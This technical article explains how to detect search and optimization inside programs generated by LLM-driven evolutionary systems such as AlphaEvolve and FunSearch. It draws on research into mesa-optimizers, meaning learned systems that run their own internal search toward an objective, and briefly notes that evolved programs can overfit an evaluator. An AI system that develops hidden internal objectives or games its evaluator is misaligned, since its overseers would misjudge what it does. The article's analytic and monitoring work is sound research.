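# Detecting search and optimization inside machine-generated programs: static and dynamic analysis

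## Generated programs that search while they run

A generated program is source code written by a language model or by an evolutionary system built around one. Many generated programs compute their answer by a fixed rule. Others search for it by trying possible answers one after another, scoring each, and returning the one with the best score. The two kinds can give identical outputs, so a test of outputs alone can pass both. Telling them apart requires examining the code without running it (static analysis) or recording what it does as it runs (dynamic analysis).

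This question is most pressing when programs are generated in large numbers. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) reports runs of 15 to 24 hours, each of which recorded more than 5,000 candidate results and algorithms. With so many to review, Bérczi relied on summaries from Google's Gemini model to learn what the runs had produced.

### The outer loop and the inner search

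In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Google DeepMind, to 67 mathematical problems. The system starts from a few simple programs and revises them in repeated rounds, which form the outer loop. In each round, a language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs. An evaluator, a fixed piece of code that the user normally supplies, then runs each new program and gives it a numerical score. The higher-scoring programs become the material for the next round.

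*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source loop that runs every new program in a sandbox with time and memory limits and scores any failing program zero. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) lists several more related systems, including LLaMEA, which evolves complete metaheuristics (general-purpose search procedures), so the programs it generates are searches by design.

A worked case shows how little the evaluator has to do with method. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n such that every graph on n vertices contains either r vertices that are all joined to one another or s vertices with no edges among them. Anyone who exhibits a graph on n vertices that avoids both patterns has proved that R(r, s) is at least n + 1. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to look for such graphs. Their loop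 starts from a program that returns an empty graph. Each new program returns two graphs, a main one with v₁ vertices and a larger "prospect". If the main graph contains a forbidden pattern, the program scores −1. Otherwise its score is

S = c·v₁ + ½·max(0, 1 − V/E)

where c is 4 if the main graph beats the record size, 2 if it ties and 1 if it falls short. V is the number of forbidden patterns in the prospect graph and E the number to expect in a random graph of the same size. The second term applies only when the prospect really is the larger of the two.

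That formula does not depend on how a program obtains its graphs, and the surviving programs use very different methods. For R(3, 13), the program first builds a large symmetric graph and then adds vertices one at a time. For each new vertex, it generates several possible sets of neighbors and briefly runs simulated annealing on each (making random changes and accepting worse results less often as the run goes on). It then keeps the best set and anneals it for longer. The annealing minimizes a weighted count of the forbidden patterns. For R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), Nagda and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve simply reproduced the right graphs from the language model's memory.

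The R(3, 13) program contains an inner search, meaning a procedure inside a generated program that tries candidates, scores them and lets the scores decide what it returns. An invented example has the same anatomy in eight lines:

```python
def place_points(n):
    best, best_score = None, -1.0
    for _ in range(10_000):
        points = random_points(n)
        score = smallest_gap(points)
        if score > best_score:
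            best, best_score = points, score
    return best
```

Each value of `points` is a candidate, one possible answer. The function `smallest_gap` is objective-like because it maps a candidate to a number that the program uses to choose between candidates. The best-so-far variables, `best` and `best_score`, hold the leading candidate and its score.

Sometimes the generated code is only one part of a larger algorithm. Assumpção and colleagues distinguish systems that evolve whole programs from systems that evolve a single component, such as a scoring function, inside an algorithm that a person wrote. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, put its generated function inside a fixed greedy skeleton. Any search the program does while running then happens in the fixed part. An analyst who reads only the generated component may find an objective-like function with no loop around it, so the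 first step is to decide which code to examine.

### AlphaEvolve's two modes

Search mode was developed because a call to a language model is slow and expensive, while scoring one graph or one arrangement of points may take almost no time. If every model call yields a program that builds a single object, ordinary local search can overtake the whole system by brute force. Georgiev and colleagues therefore had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for a good object. Each program is a search heuristic with a fixed time budget (100 seconds in their example), and its score is the score of the best object it finds in that time. One slow model call can thus start a search through millions of candidates.

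The evaluator can also start a new heuristic from the best construction so far and score it by how much it improves that construction. Heuristics that explore broadly tend to do well early in a run, while those that make small, problem-specific repairs do well later, so the final construction often comes from several specialized heuristics applied in sequence. The last one might achieve very little if run alone from a random start.

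Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that programs from search mode are hard to interpret, and that the gain in performance comes with a possible loss of insight into the process. The mathematical object a program finds is still definite, and people can study it. For the Tammes problem, which asks how far apart N points on a sphere can be, the evolved programs often consisted of case-by-case checks for particular small N followed by an optimization procedure. With generous search times, those procedures could become "obscure or long". Prompt hints that encouraged shorter code or shorter searches helped somewhat.

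Generalizer mode is harder because the program must solve the problem for any given size n, and the evaluator averages its performance over a range of sizes. The hope is that the model will find a pattern in good solutions for small n and turn it into a construction for all n. The clearest success was in stacking n identical blocks to lean as far as possible over the edge of a table. The best overhang is half the harmonic number, ½(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). Within a few rounds, AlphaEvolve produced a program that computes the harmonic numbers in one loop and uses them in a second loop to position each block. The program has loops and arithmetic, but it applies a fixed rule and never compares two arrangements of blocks.

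Whether a program was evolved in search mode or generalizer mode doesn't determine whether it is a solver or a rule. For the Thomson problem (place N charges on a sphere so that their energy is least), Georgiev and colleagues prompted for programs that were fast, short and readable, and scored them on 21 values of N between 4 and 500. Most of the resulting programs still started from a heuristic or random arrangement and refined it by a few steps of gradient descent or random perturbation. Finding a general rule can also involve search. In their work on a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the idea was that AlphaEvolve could solve small grids by brute force and then guess the general pattern from the results, so one population may well contain both solvers and rules.

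### Reasons to check

The aim is often simply to learn what the outer loop has found. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that a higher score may come from new algorithmic structure, retuned constants, a recombination of ideas the model already had, or overfitting to the evaluator. Bérczi makes a similar point with the toy problem of packing equal circles into a square. Once the checker is correct, the code that proposes circle centers may be anything from a hard-coded pattern to randomized local improvement.

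This difference affects what mathematicians can do next. For the three-dimensional finite field Kakeya problem, generalizer mode produced an explicit construction. A second AI system then derived and proved a formula for its size, and a third turned the proof into a machine-checked one. Georgiev and colleagues note that the optimization built into the Thomson programs makes any formal analysis of behavior for large N difficult. A fixed rule gives mathematicians a definite construction to analyze, though proving results about it may still be hard.

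Running time is a more everyday concern. The block-stacking program's running time is proportional to n, which is clear from its two loops. One of Bérczi's evolved programs rebuilds a planar graph from copies that each lack one vertex. It picks a vertex with the fewest neighbors, goes through the possible sets of neighbors, discards those that give wrong degree or triangle counts, and accepts a set when the rebuilt graph reproduces all the copies. A planar graph always has a vertex with at most five neighbors, so the number of sets to try grows at worst like n⁵, and doubling the size of the graph can multiply that number by 32.

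Some programs instead stop at a time limit. *HeurEvo* (Wu, Barbalho and colleagues, 2026) evolves programs that mix heuristics with calls to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, under a two-minute limit. One plan for the traveling salesperson problem allots 9 seconds to building tours, 20 to local improvement, 32 and 42 to two solver-based stages, and the rest to the approach that has worked best in that run. The running time of such a program is easy to predict, but the quality of its answer varies with the speed of the machine.

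Behavior on new inputs is less predictable for both kinds of program. The evaluator for the olympiad problem scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, and one resulting program was optimal on those grids but inconsistent on other sizes. Nagda and colleagues report that each Ramsey search seems specific to the case it was evolved for, even when given a reasonably long run on another. Finding inner search in a program therefore doesn't show whether it will generalize, but it does suggest what kind of failure to test for. A fixed rule based on the wrong pattern will return the same wrong answer regardless of machine speed or time budget. A solver that scores candidates against the true objective can reject bad ones, but it may run out of time before it finds a good one.

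Some users may want to accept only search-free code, for example because they need a provable formula or a guaranteed response time. The Thomson programs suggest that asking for short, readable code is not enough. A time limit is not enough either, because a small search can finish within a short limit. *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of search techniques in combinatorial geometry, restricts search more directly. Its evaluator allows each evolved program at most 1,000 calls to the supplied geometry checker and at most 32 returned candidates. A program could still search without calling the checker by scoring candidates with a fast formula of its own, so enforcing a ban on search requires some way to detect it.

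In AlphaEvolve's search mode, by contrast, users ask for programs that search. A detector used there identifies the kind of search a program runs, and a positive result does not imply that anything is wrong.

### Reading code and running it

*OOPredictor* (2025), a paper on compiler optimization, defines static analysis as analysis of the code itself before it runs. The same methods can be used to look for inner search, mainly with three representations of a program. `place_points` can illustrate each.

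- The syntax tree (in full, abstract syntax tree or AST) is a tree of the program's statements and expressions. Here it has a `for` statement with an `if` beneath it, and beneath the `if` an assignment to `best`.
- The call graph is a map of which functions can call which others. Here it has arrows from `place_points` to `random_points` and `smallest_gap`.
- Data flow means the paths by which a value computed in one place affects values elsewhere. Here the result of `smallest_gap` reaches the `if` test, which controls what `best` holds and so what the function returns.

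Data flow is the most informative evidence of search. The block-stacking program also has loops in its syntax tree, but it never uses a score to choose which of two answers to keep. Simpler measurements are easy to run on many programs but reveal less. Pelleriti and colleagues ran static measurements on 10,672 evolved programs and found that in mathematical runs, the best program had a median of 1.7 times as many numeric constants as the starting program. That increase shows that the programs changed, but not whether they search.

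Dynamic analysis produces a trace, which here means the recorded sequence of candidates and scores from one run. A trace of `place_points` might begin with three arrangements that score 0.12, 0.09 and 0.31, after which `best` holds the third. Pelleriti and colleagues use "search trace" differently, for the full record of an outer loop. *OOPredictor* describes two ways to collect data from a running program. Instrumenting adds snippets of code that record what happens, and sampling interrupts the program at intervals to look at its state. Inner search usually calls for instrumenting, since sampling would miss nearly all of a million quick candidates. Both methods slow the program down, so a program with a 100-second time limit will test fewer candidates and possibly return a different answer.

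Static and dynamic analysis can each miss a search. In one AlphaEvolve experiment, Georgiev and colleagues let evolved programs call language models while they ran, with the task of guessing a hidden mathematical function. A typical program collected facts about the function, asked a model to write a custom search procedure, and executed the reply. Static analysis of such a program could find the request and the call that executes the reply, but not the search procedure itself. Dynamic analysis covers only the inputs someone chose to run. If a program returns stored answers for small cases and optimizes only for larger ones, a trace from a small case will record no search.

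### How to score a detector

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 of 100 programs contain an inner search, and that a detector flags 10 programs, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 8/10, or 0.80, and its recall is 8/16, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high. Here it is 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50), or about 0.62.

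These figures depend on the collection. If 95 of 100 programs contain an inner search, as might happen in search mode, a detector that flags every program has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.97, even though it can't distinguish programs that search from those that don't. A high F1 therefore means little unless the share of programs that contain a search is also reported.

An average score can also hide poor results on the category that matters. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label edits to evolved programs using nine types, such as hyperparameter tuning or bug fix. On a sample of 200 edits, they compared its labels with those of people who had not seen the model's labels. Pooled over all labels, F1 was 0.90. The complete set of labels matched on 74.5% of edits, and agreement failed for one type, edits that add an external dependency. The labels describe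 changes to code, so the F1 score does not measure how well inner search can be detected. The failure on dependencies still matters, because importing an outside library is one of the easiest ways for a program to get an optimizer.

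## What counts as optimization inside a program

The usual starting point is a definition from research on neural networks. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans, policies or strategies, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. They were concerned that training might produce a model that is itself an optimizer, which they named a mesa-optimizer. Their training process corresponds to the outer loop, and their mesa-optimizer to a generated program with an inner search.

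On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did. Similarly, a search can produce a program that doesn't itself run a search.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that it would be hard to tell whether a given neural network is a mesa-optimizer, because people can't easily interpret networks and because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Source code is much easier to read than a network's weights, but the lack of a definition is a problem for programs too. *Defining optimization*, an undated research wiki page, reports that there is still no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it.

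### Four conditions to look for in code

Hubinger and colleagues give a one-sentence definition. It is easier to apply to source code when split into four conditions, though their paper does not split it this way.

- There is a space of candidates. Programs rarely write this space out, so an analyst has to infer it from the type and range of a variable: n points in a unit square, say, or any ordering of a list of cities.
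- The program has a way to produce candidates. This could be a random draw, a loop over a list, a call to `itertools.permutations`, or a line that makes a small change to the current candidate.
- The program scores candidates. Sometimes there is a named objective-like function such as `smallest_gap`, and sometimes only an arithmetic expression inside an `if` test.
- The scores select. Typical signs are `if score > best_score`, a call to `min` or `max`, or a sort followed by taking the first item. A program that computes a score only to print it fails this condition.

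The same search can look quite different in code. The loop in `place_points` could be written as one line, `max((random_points(n) for _ in range(10_000)), key=smallest_gap)`, which meets all four conditions without an explicit best-so-far variable.

### Eight test programs

The eight short programs below are invented, though the greedy packer follows the layout of a real system. They omit imports and small helper functions.

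```python
# 1. Closed formula: n evenly spaced angles on a circle
def even_angles(n):
    return [2 * pi * k / n for k in range(n)]

# 2. Stored table: coordinates that an earlier search found
TABLE = {3: [(0, 0), (1, 0.268), (0.268, 1)],
         5: [(0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5)]}
def stored_points(n):
    return TABLE[n]

# 3. Minimum of a fixed list of ten
COSTS = [31, 27, 44, 19, 52, 38, 23, 61, 35, 48]
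def lowest_cost():
    return min(COSTS)

# 4. Newton's method for the square root of a positive number
def square_root(a):
    x = a
    while abs(x * x - a) > 1e-9 * a:
        x = (x + a / x) / 2
    return x

# 5. Greedy bin packing with an evolved priority function
def pack(items, capacity):
    room = [capacity] * len(items)      # space left in each bin
    for item in items:
        fits = [b for b in range(len(room)) if room[b] >= item]
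        chosen = max(fits, key=lambda b: priority(item, room[b]))
        room[chosen] -= item
    return room

def priority(item, space):              # the evolved part
    return item - space                 # here: prefer the tightest fit

# 6. Random search with 10,000 draws: place_points(n), as above

# 7. Hill climber with a time limit
def climb(n, seconds=10):
    points = random_points(n)
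    score = smallest_gap(points)
    stop = time.monotonic() + seconds
    while time.monotonic() < stop:
        trial = nudge_one(points)       # move one point slightly
        trial_score = smallest_gap(trial)
        if trial_score > score:
            points, score = trial, trial_score
    return points

# 8. One call to a library minimizer
def settle(n):
    return scipy.optimize.minimize(energy, random_angles(n)).x
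```

The last program uses SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. The function `energy` adds up the repulsion between n equal charges at the given angles on a circle. The charges settle into even spacing, so `settle` returns the same polygon as the closed formula, apart from a rotation and small numerical errors.

Half of the programs are easy to classify. The closed formula and the stored table don't produce or score candidates when they run. The table holds more than one arrangement, but the program picks one by the value of n, not by its quality. Hubinger and colleagues similarly say that a model that learns a separate output for each input will never be a mesa-optimizer. Random search and the hill climber clearly meet all four conditions.

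The library call also meets them, but the generated code shows only a starting point and an objective-like function. The steps that produce new candidates and choose between them are in SciPy, so a reader has to know what `minimize` does to recognize the call as optimization.

Taking the minimum of a fixed list trivially meets all four conditions. There are ten candidates, each is its own score, and `min` selects one. But the list never changes, so the function always returns 19, and a programmer could replace its body with `return 19`. If the definition has no minimum size, much ordinary code counts as optimization.

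Newton's method is harder to classify. It produces a series of estimates, and the test in the `while` line measures the error in each one. For a = 2, it tests 2, 1.5, 1.41667, 1.414216 and 1.41421356. It never compares two estimates and keeps the better one. The error only determines when the loop stops, so whether the program selects by score depends on whether returning the first estimate that is good enough counts as selection.

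### FunSearch's greedy skeleton

Greedy bin packing is the hardest of the eight to classify and the closest to real generated code. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, found that FunSearch generally did better with a human-written skeleton, because the language model didn't have to keep recreating familiar program structure and risk breaking it. Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible. The human-written loop takes the items one at a time and uses the evolved function to help choose a bin for each. In the version above, the evolved function is the ordinary tightest-fit rule.

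Whether `pack` contains an inner search depends on whether a candidate is a bin or a packing. When `pack` places a single item, the candidates are the bins with enough room, `priority` scores them, and `max` picks the one with the highest score, so all four conditions hold. They don't all hold if the candidates are whole packings, because the program builds only one packing and never compares it with another. The code also never refers to the number of bins used, which is the evaluator's objective.

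FunSearch's best-known result has the same structure. A cap set is a collection of vectors, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that doesn't break this rule. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors to rank, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the brute-force search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰. Using the evolved priority function, the greedy loop makes one pass through the ranking and builds a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions. Most of the searching took place in the outer loop, which drew on the order of a million samples from the language model.

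### Running a search and storing its result

Cap sets also show that one answer can take several forms. Google DeepMind's *FunSearch* repository contains evolved functions that construct large cap sets, along with the finished sets as numbers. For the 512-vector set, Romera-Paredes and colleagues also simplified the evolved program by hand into an explicit construction. The evolved greedy program ranks vectors every time it runs, while reading the finished set from a file involves no scoring.

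Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a question of where the optimization takes place, and they offer a simple model of when each option is better. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining possibilities in half. Suppose that the outer loop can apply P bits in total, and that the task has N different cases, each needing its own answer. A program that can search supplies x bits of its own in each case, but the outer loop has to use up f(x) bits to find such a program. The total for each case is then

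(P − f(x))/N + x

The first term shrinks as N grows because the outer loop spreads its effort over all the cases, while the second stays the same because the program can apply its whole search to each case. Without any inner search the total is P/N, so searching is better when N is greater than f(x)/x. Suppose a search routine takes 100 bits to find and supplies 20 bits per case. Then storing answers is better for fewer than five cases, and searching is better for more than five.

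Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and nobody knows f(x) for a real outer loop. The general point is still plausible, though. For example, a table of coordinates is a good solution when the program has to handle two values of n, but a poor one when it has to handle a thousand.

Pressure on code length and running time should also affect whether programs search or store results. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a long maze, where a list of every turn takes more space than a general path-finding routine. An outer loop that favors short programs may therefore favor search even if it tests programs on only one maze. A penalty on running time favors stored results. FunSearch applies both pressures to some extent, since it favors shorter programs when it picks examples for the language model and discards programs that exceed a time limit.

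Many real programs will combine stored answers with search. A program might load good coordinates from a table and then improve them with a few hundred small changes, much as AlphaEvolve's later heuristics start from the best construction so far. Such a program contains an inner search by any reasonable standard, though most of the quality of its answer may come from the table.

### Optimization power in bits

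One alternative is to ignore the algorithm and measure how good the result is. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed calculating the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then taking the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. A program that reaches the best 1 in 1,024 candidates has achieved log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result is worth log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

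This produces an odd ranking of the test programs, in which the highest score goes to one that does no searching. The minimum of ten values scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Random search scores about 13 bits, since the best of 10,000 draws will typically rank near the top 1 in 10,000. A table that stores the best arrangement it finds also scores 13 bits. The closed formula scores highest because it returns the exact optimum, which randomly chosen angles have zero probability of matching, so only floating-point rounding keeps its score finite.

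Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised a related objection. One pointed out that his measure ignores the number of trials, and another distinguished power, which can be observed from outside, from effort, which depends on the search procedure. Yudkowsky noted that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, while the chess computer had to do new work in every game. His measure also needs a baseline. The same answer earns fewer bits against a neat grid of points than against a random arrangement, because the grid is much harder to beat. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right baseline is basically the entire problem.

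A measure of optimization in bits is more useful alongside a count of the candidates the program scored. Picking the best of n random candidates yields roughly log₂ n bits. If a program scores 10,000 candidates and returns an answer worth 30 bits, random sampling accounts for about 13 of them. The other 17 must come from a search that uses earlier scores to choose later candidates, or from knowledge already in the code.

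### Selection, control and amortized optimization

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that people use "optimization" for two different things. A selection process, such as simulated annealing, can try any option, get feedback on it and try again, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt. The process can't go back, and each action affects what it can do next.

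On this view, random search, the hill climber and the library call are all selection. Taking the minimum of a fixed list is also selection, since Demski's most basic example is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, with limited power because it gets only one pass. The hill climber also has an element of control, since Demski suggests that a search that considers only small changes to its current option uses a kind of controller to decide where to look.

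The distinction is most helpful for greedy packing. FunSearch's bin-packing problem is online, so the program must place each item as it arrives. As a whole, `pack` is a controller, because every placement is final and limits later ones, but within each step it selects among bins. Demski describes chess programs in the same way, as controllers with a search inside, and suggests that the two terms may describe ways of analyzing a system more than kinds of system. That would explain why applying the four conditions to `pack` led to two answers. But a chess program examines many possible continuations before it moves, whereas `pack` looks only at the current item.

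Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes two kinds of optimization. Direct optimization computes an answer for each new case, as a chess engine does when it builds a tree of possible moves. Amortized optimization uses a set of solved cases to learn a mapping from inputs to answers, then applies that mapping to new inputs with little computation. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but that work is spread over many uses.

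Random search, the hill climber and the library call are direct. The evolved priority function is close to amortized, since the outer loop did the optimization once and `pack` reuses the result for every item. The match isn't exact, because FunSearch scored whole programs on their results and did not fit a function to solved examples. The stored table is an extreme case that can't handle a new n. Millidge also describes hybrids such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which uses a learned function to start its search from promising moves and to avoid playing out every line. The closed formula doesn't fit either category well, because someone may have derived it by geometry without optimization.

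Millidge expects direct optimizers to keep improving with more computing time, and the performance of amortized ones to depend on how well their mapping generalizes. This matches the practical differences between solvers and fixed rules, so the distinction is useful for generated programs, though it doesn't help much with small cases such as Newton's method.

### Recovery from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a very different account. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states toward a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. Flint's first example is a short Python program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly moving its estimate down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate with a debugger while the program runs, the later steps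 correct it and the program still converges on the right answer. After a change like this, most code would crash, give a wrong answer or not use the altered variable at all.

Not every initial estimate works, although Flint says it can be any number. At 0, the slope is zero, so the loop stops immediately. Starting at −1 leads to −√2, and with his step size, starting at 25 makes the estimates grow without limit. His definition still holds, because under it every optimizing system recovers only within a limited range.

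The test gives surprising results on the eight programs. Newton's method, a doubtful case under the four conditions, passes easily because the loop still finds the root if `x` is replaced with any other positive number. Random search does worse. If someone overwrites `best` with a bad arrangement after 5,000 draws but leaves `best_score` alone, the program recovers only if one of the remaining draws beats the old record, which happens half the time. The hill climber does even worse if someone replaces `points` but not `score`. It compares small changes to a bad arrangement with the score of a good one, so it will probably reject them all until time runs out. It is likely to recover only if `score` is also changed to match the new points.

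Recovery is therefore a poor substitute for the four conditions, since it depends on bookkeeping details that have little to do with whether a program searches. It also includes processes that few people would call searches, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree, which increases with the range of disturbances a system can absorb. *Defining optimization* also accepts such cases, calling them "boring optimization".

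Flint also considers retargetability, which is how easily a small change could give a system a different target. This is closer to what an analyst wants to know. Replacing `smallest_gap` in the hill climber makes it optimize something else. Newton's method has no part that can be swapped this way, because the square root is built into its update formula.

### Is explicit search too narrow?

Demski mainly criticizes the 2019 definition for leaving out control. A guided missile might keep a model of its target's position and calculate its course from formulas, without any search. It would pursue a goal effectively but not count as an optimizer. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no explicit target inside them. Demski worries that a system could push powerfully toward a bad outcome without meeting the definition. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search is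 enough to produce coherent objectives, but said in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

Evan Hubinger defended the narrow definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a definition based on behavior might be easier to use, since training mostly selects for behavior. Hubinger replied that behavior in training doesn't show whether a model searches for good answers or follows heuristics that give the same answers. The two kinds of model may act very differently in new situations, so their internal structure matters. He objected to behavioral definitions only because they make it hard to work out which kind of model training will produce.

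The narrow definition seems better for generated programs, because the practical reasons for checking them depend on whether the code tries and compares candidates. An evaluator that sees only outputs has the same problem as Hubinger's training process, but an analyst can read the code. Demski's criticism still limits what the analyst can conclude from a negative result. A program with no inner search may be the product of intense optimization by the outer loop, and an evolved feedback rule could manage a server's load very effectively without comparing two options.

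### A working definition in degrees

Because some programs are borderline, three questions with graded answers seem better suited than one yes-or-no question: how many candidates the program scores in one run, how much the scores influence which candidates it tries later, and how much they determine what it returns. The answers below are judgments about the eight test programs, not published results.

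| Program | Candidates scored in one run | Do scores steer later candidates? | Do scores decide the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed formula | 0 | No | No |
| Stored table | 0 | No | No |
| Minimum of a fixed list | 10 | No | Yes |
| Newton's method | 5 for a = 2 | Yes, through the update formula | Only by stopping the loop |
| Greedy bin packing | Bins: up to the square of the number of items. Packings: 0 | Yes, each choice changes the room left | Bin by bin, never between packings |
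| Random search | 10,000 | No | Yes |
| Hill climber | As many as fit in the time limit | Yes | Yes |
| Library minimizer | Varies, inside the library | Yes | Yes |

The steering entry for Newton's method follows from some algebra. The line `x = (x + a / x) / 2` is the same as subtracting (x² − a)/(2x) from x, so the size and direction of each step depend on the current error. A reader who looks only for a score passed from one line to the next would miss this.

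The number of scores can be misleading by itself. With 100 items, `pack` may call `priority` up to 10,000 times, as many times as random search calls `smallest_gap`. But random search compares 10,000 complete answers with those calls, while `pack` compares none. Any count therefore has to be reported with a definition of the candidates, which for most purposes should be complete answers.

On these three questions, random search, the hill climber and the library minimizer clearly contain an inner search, and the closed formula and the stored table clearly don't. The fixed list, Newton's method and greedy packing are borderline, and whether to count them depends on the purpose. A user who needs a guaranteed response time can ignore a list of ten, while a mathematician looking for a formula may want to know about all three borderline programs. The choice also affects a detector's measured precision.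 A detector that flags every program except the formula and the table has a precision of 1 if the borderline programs count as searches and 0.5 if they don't.

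## Finding calls to known optimizers

Of the eight test programs, the library minimizer is the easiest to detect automatically, because the optimizer's name appears in its code. Checking for such names requires a list of known optimization functions and a way to tell whether a program can call any of them.

A list of known optimizers would include the minimizers and linear-programming routines in `scipy.optimize`, and integer-programming solvers such as Gurobi, which look for the best solution in which some variables must be whole numbers. SAT solvers would belong on it too, because they search for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, even though their only score is pass or fail. So would optimizers from machine-learning libraries, such as PyTorch's `torch.optim.Adam`, which uses a form of gradient descent.

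### From a file to a path

This invented ten-line program does the same job as `settle`, with the optimizer's name less obvious:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy import optimize as opt

solve = opt.minimize

def refine(angles):
    return solve(energy, angles).x

def arrange(n):
    return refine(np.linspace(0, 6, n))
```

A text search for `scipy.optimize.minimize` finds nothing, because no line contains that string. The check finds it in five steps:

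1. Parse the file into a syntax tree, for example with Python's `ast` module. Comments disappear at this stage, so a comment about optimization can't raise a flag.
2. List the imports. Here they are NumPy and the `optimize` part of SciPy.
3. Resolve the aliases. `opt` stands for `scipy.optimize`, so `solve` stands for `scipy.optimize.minimize`.
4. Build the call graph. `arrange` calls `numpy.linspace` and `refine`, and `refine` calls `scipy.optimize.minimize`.
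5. Look for a path from the function that the evaluator calls to any function on the list. The path here is `arrange` → `refine` → `scipy.optimize.minimize`.

The last step matters because programs often include libraries they don't use. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a call-graph builder for Python and reports a test on 76 projects that listed the network library Paramiko as a requirement. Twelve of those projects never called Paramiko.

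The analyst can also use a flag to decide where to look next. SciPy's `minimize` takes the function to minimize as its first argument, so `energy` is the objective-like function in the flagged line. With gradient optimizers, a program typically creates an object with `torch.optim.Adam(...)` and then calls its `step` method in a loop. Many unrelated objects have a method called `step`, so it is safer to flag the line that creates the optimizer.

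### What evolved circle-packing programs call

Several groups have published evolved programs for the same geometry problem, so it is a good test of the check on real generated code. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of about 2.635.

OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, began with a program that places the circles directly. The program puts one in the center, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in an outer ring, and leaves the last at its default position in a corner. It then moves any center outside the square back inside and calculates how large each circle can be. The evolved part of the file imports only NumPy, so the check raises no flag. A search for suspicious words would wrongly flag the program, because its description includes the phrase "attempts to maximize the sum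 of their radii".

The slides in Sharma's *OpenEvolve* show how the code changed. At generation 10, the program had a central circle of radius 0.1675 and a ring of six circles of radius 0.1035. At generation 100, it had rows of typed-in coordinates. Both versions still used fixed rules. The final program instead builds a rough starting arrangement and passes it to SciPy's `minimize` with the SLSQP method (sequential least-squares programming). OpenEvolve's package page lists the final result at generation 460.

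SLSQP approximates the problem near the current arrangement with a simpler one that has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It solves this problem, moves toward the solution and repeats. The OpenEvolve program gives it 78 variables (two coordinates and a radius for each circle) and 325 constraints against overlap, one for each pair of circles. The saved copy of the program has a recorded score of 2.6343, or 99.97% of AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

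An import check flags this program because `construct_packing` calls `minimize` directly. Running the same check on the best program of each generation would show when the run switched from fixed arrangements to a solver. The switch happened despite the starting file's description of itself as "constructor-based". *Helix* (2026) similarly prompts its model to improve a function that "directly produces a specific arrangement" of the 26 circles. Such wording states a goal but doesn't stop a program from importing SciPy. Sharma lists whether to allow existing libraries among the things to watch out for.

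*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) used 150 generations to evolve a program that arranges circles. The program first places circles along a spiral, each turned from the last by the golden angle (about 137.5 degrees), and puts some at corners and edges. It refines the arrangement with SLSQP and explores more widely with simulated annealing, which alternates between moving individual circles and rotating whole rings. The program sometimes raises the annealing temperature again so that it accepts worse arrangements more often and doesn't settle on one too early.

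This program scored 2.635983 under a checker that tolerates errors of up to one millionth. Lange and colleagues then made the arrangement exactly valid by shrinking every radius by 10⁻⁸, which lowered the score to 2.6359828. A separate run with an exact checker reached 2.635978 but needed more samples.

An import check would catch the SLSQP step, normally a call to `scipy.optimize.minimize` in Python. The spiral is a fixed rule, so it has no search to detect. Programs usually implement simulated annealing as an ordinary loop, which a check against a list of library functions can't identify. The check would therefore be right to flag the program, but it would report only the local refinement and omit the exploratory annealing. If someone deleted the SciPy call, the check would pass the program even though it still searches.

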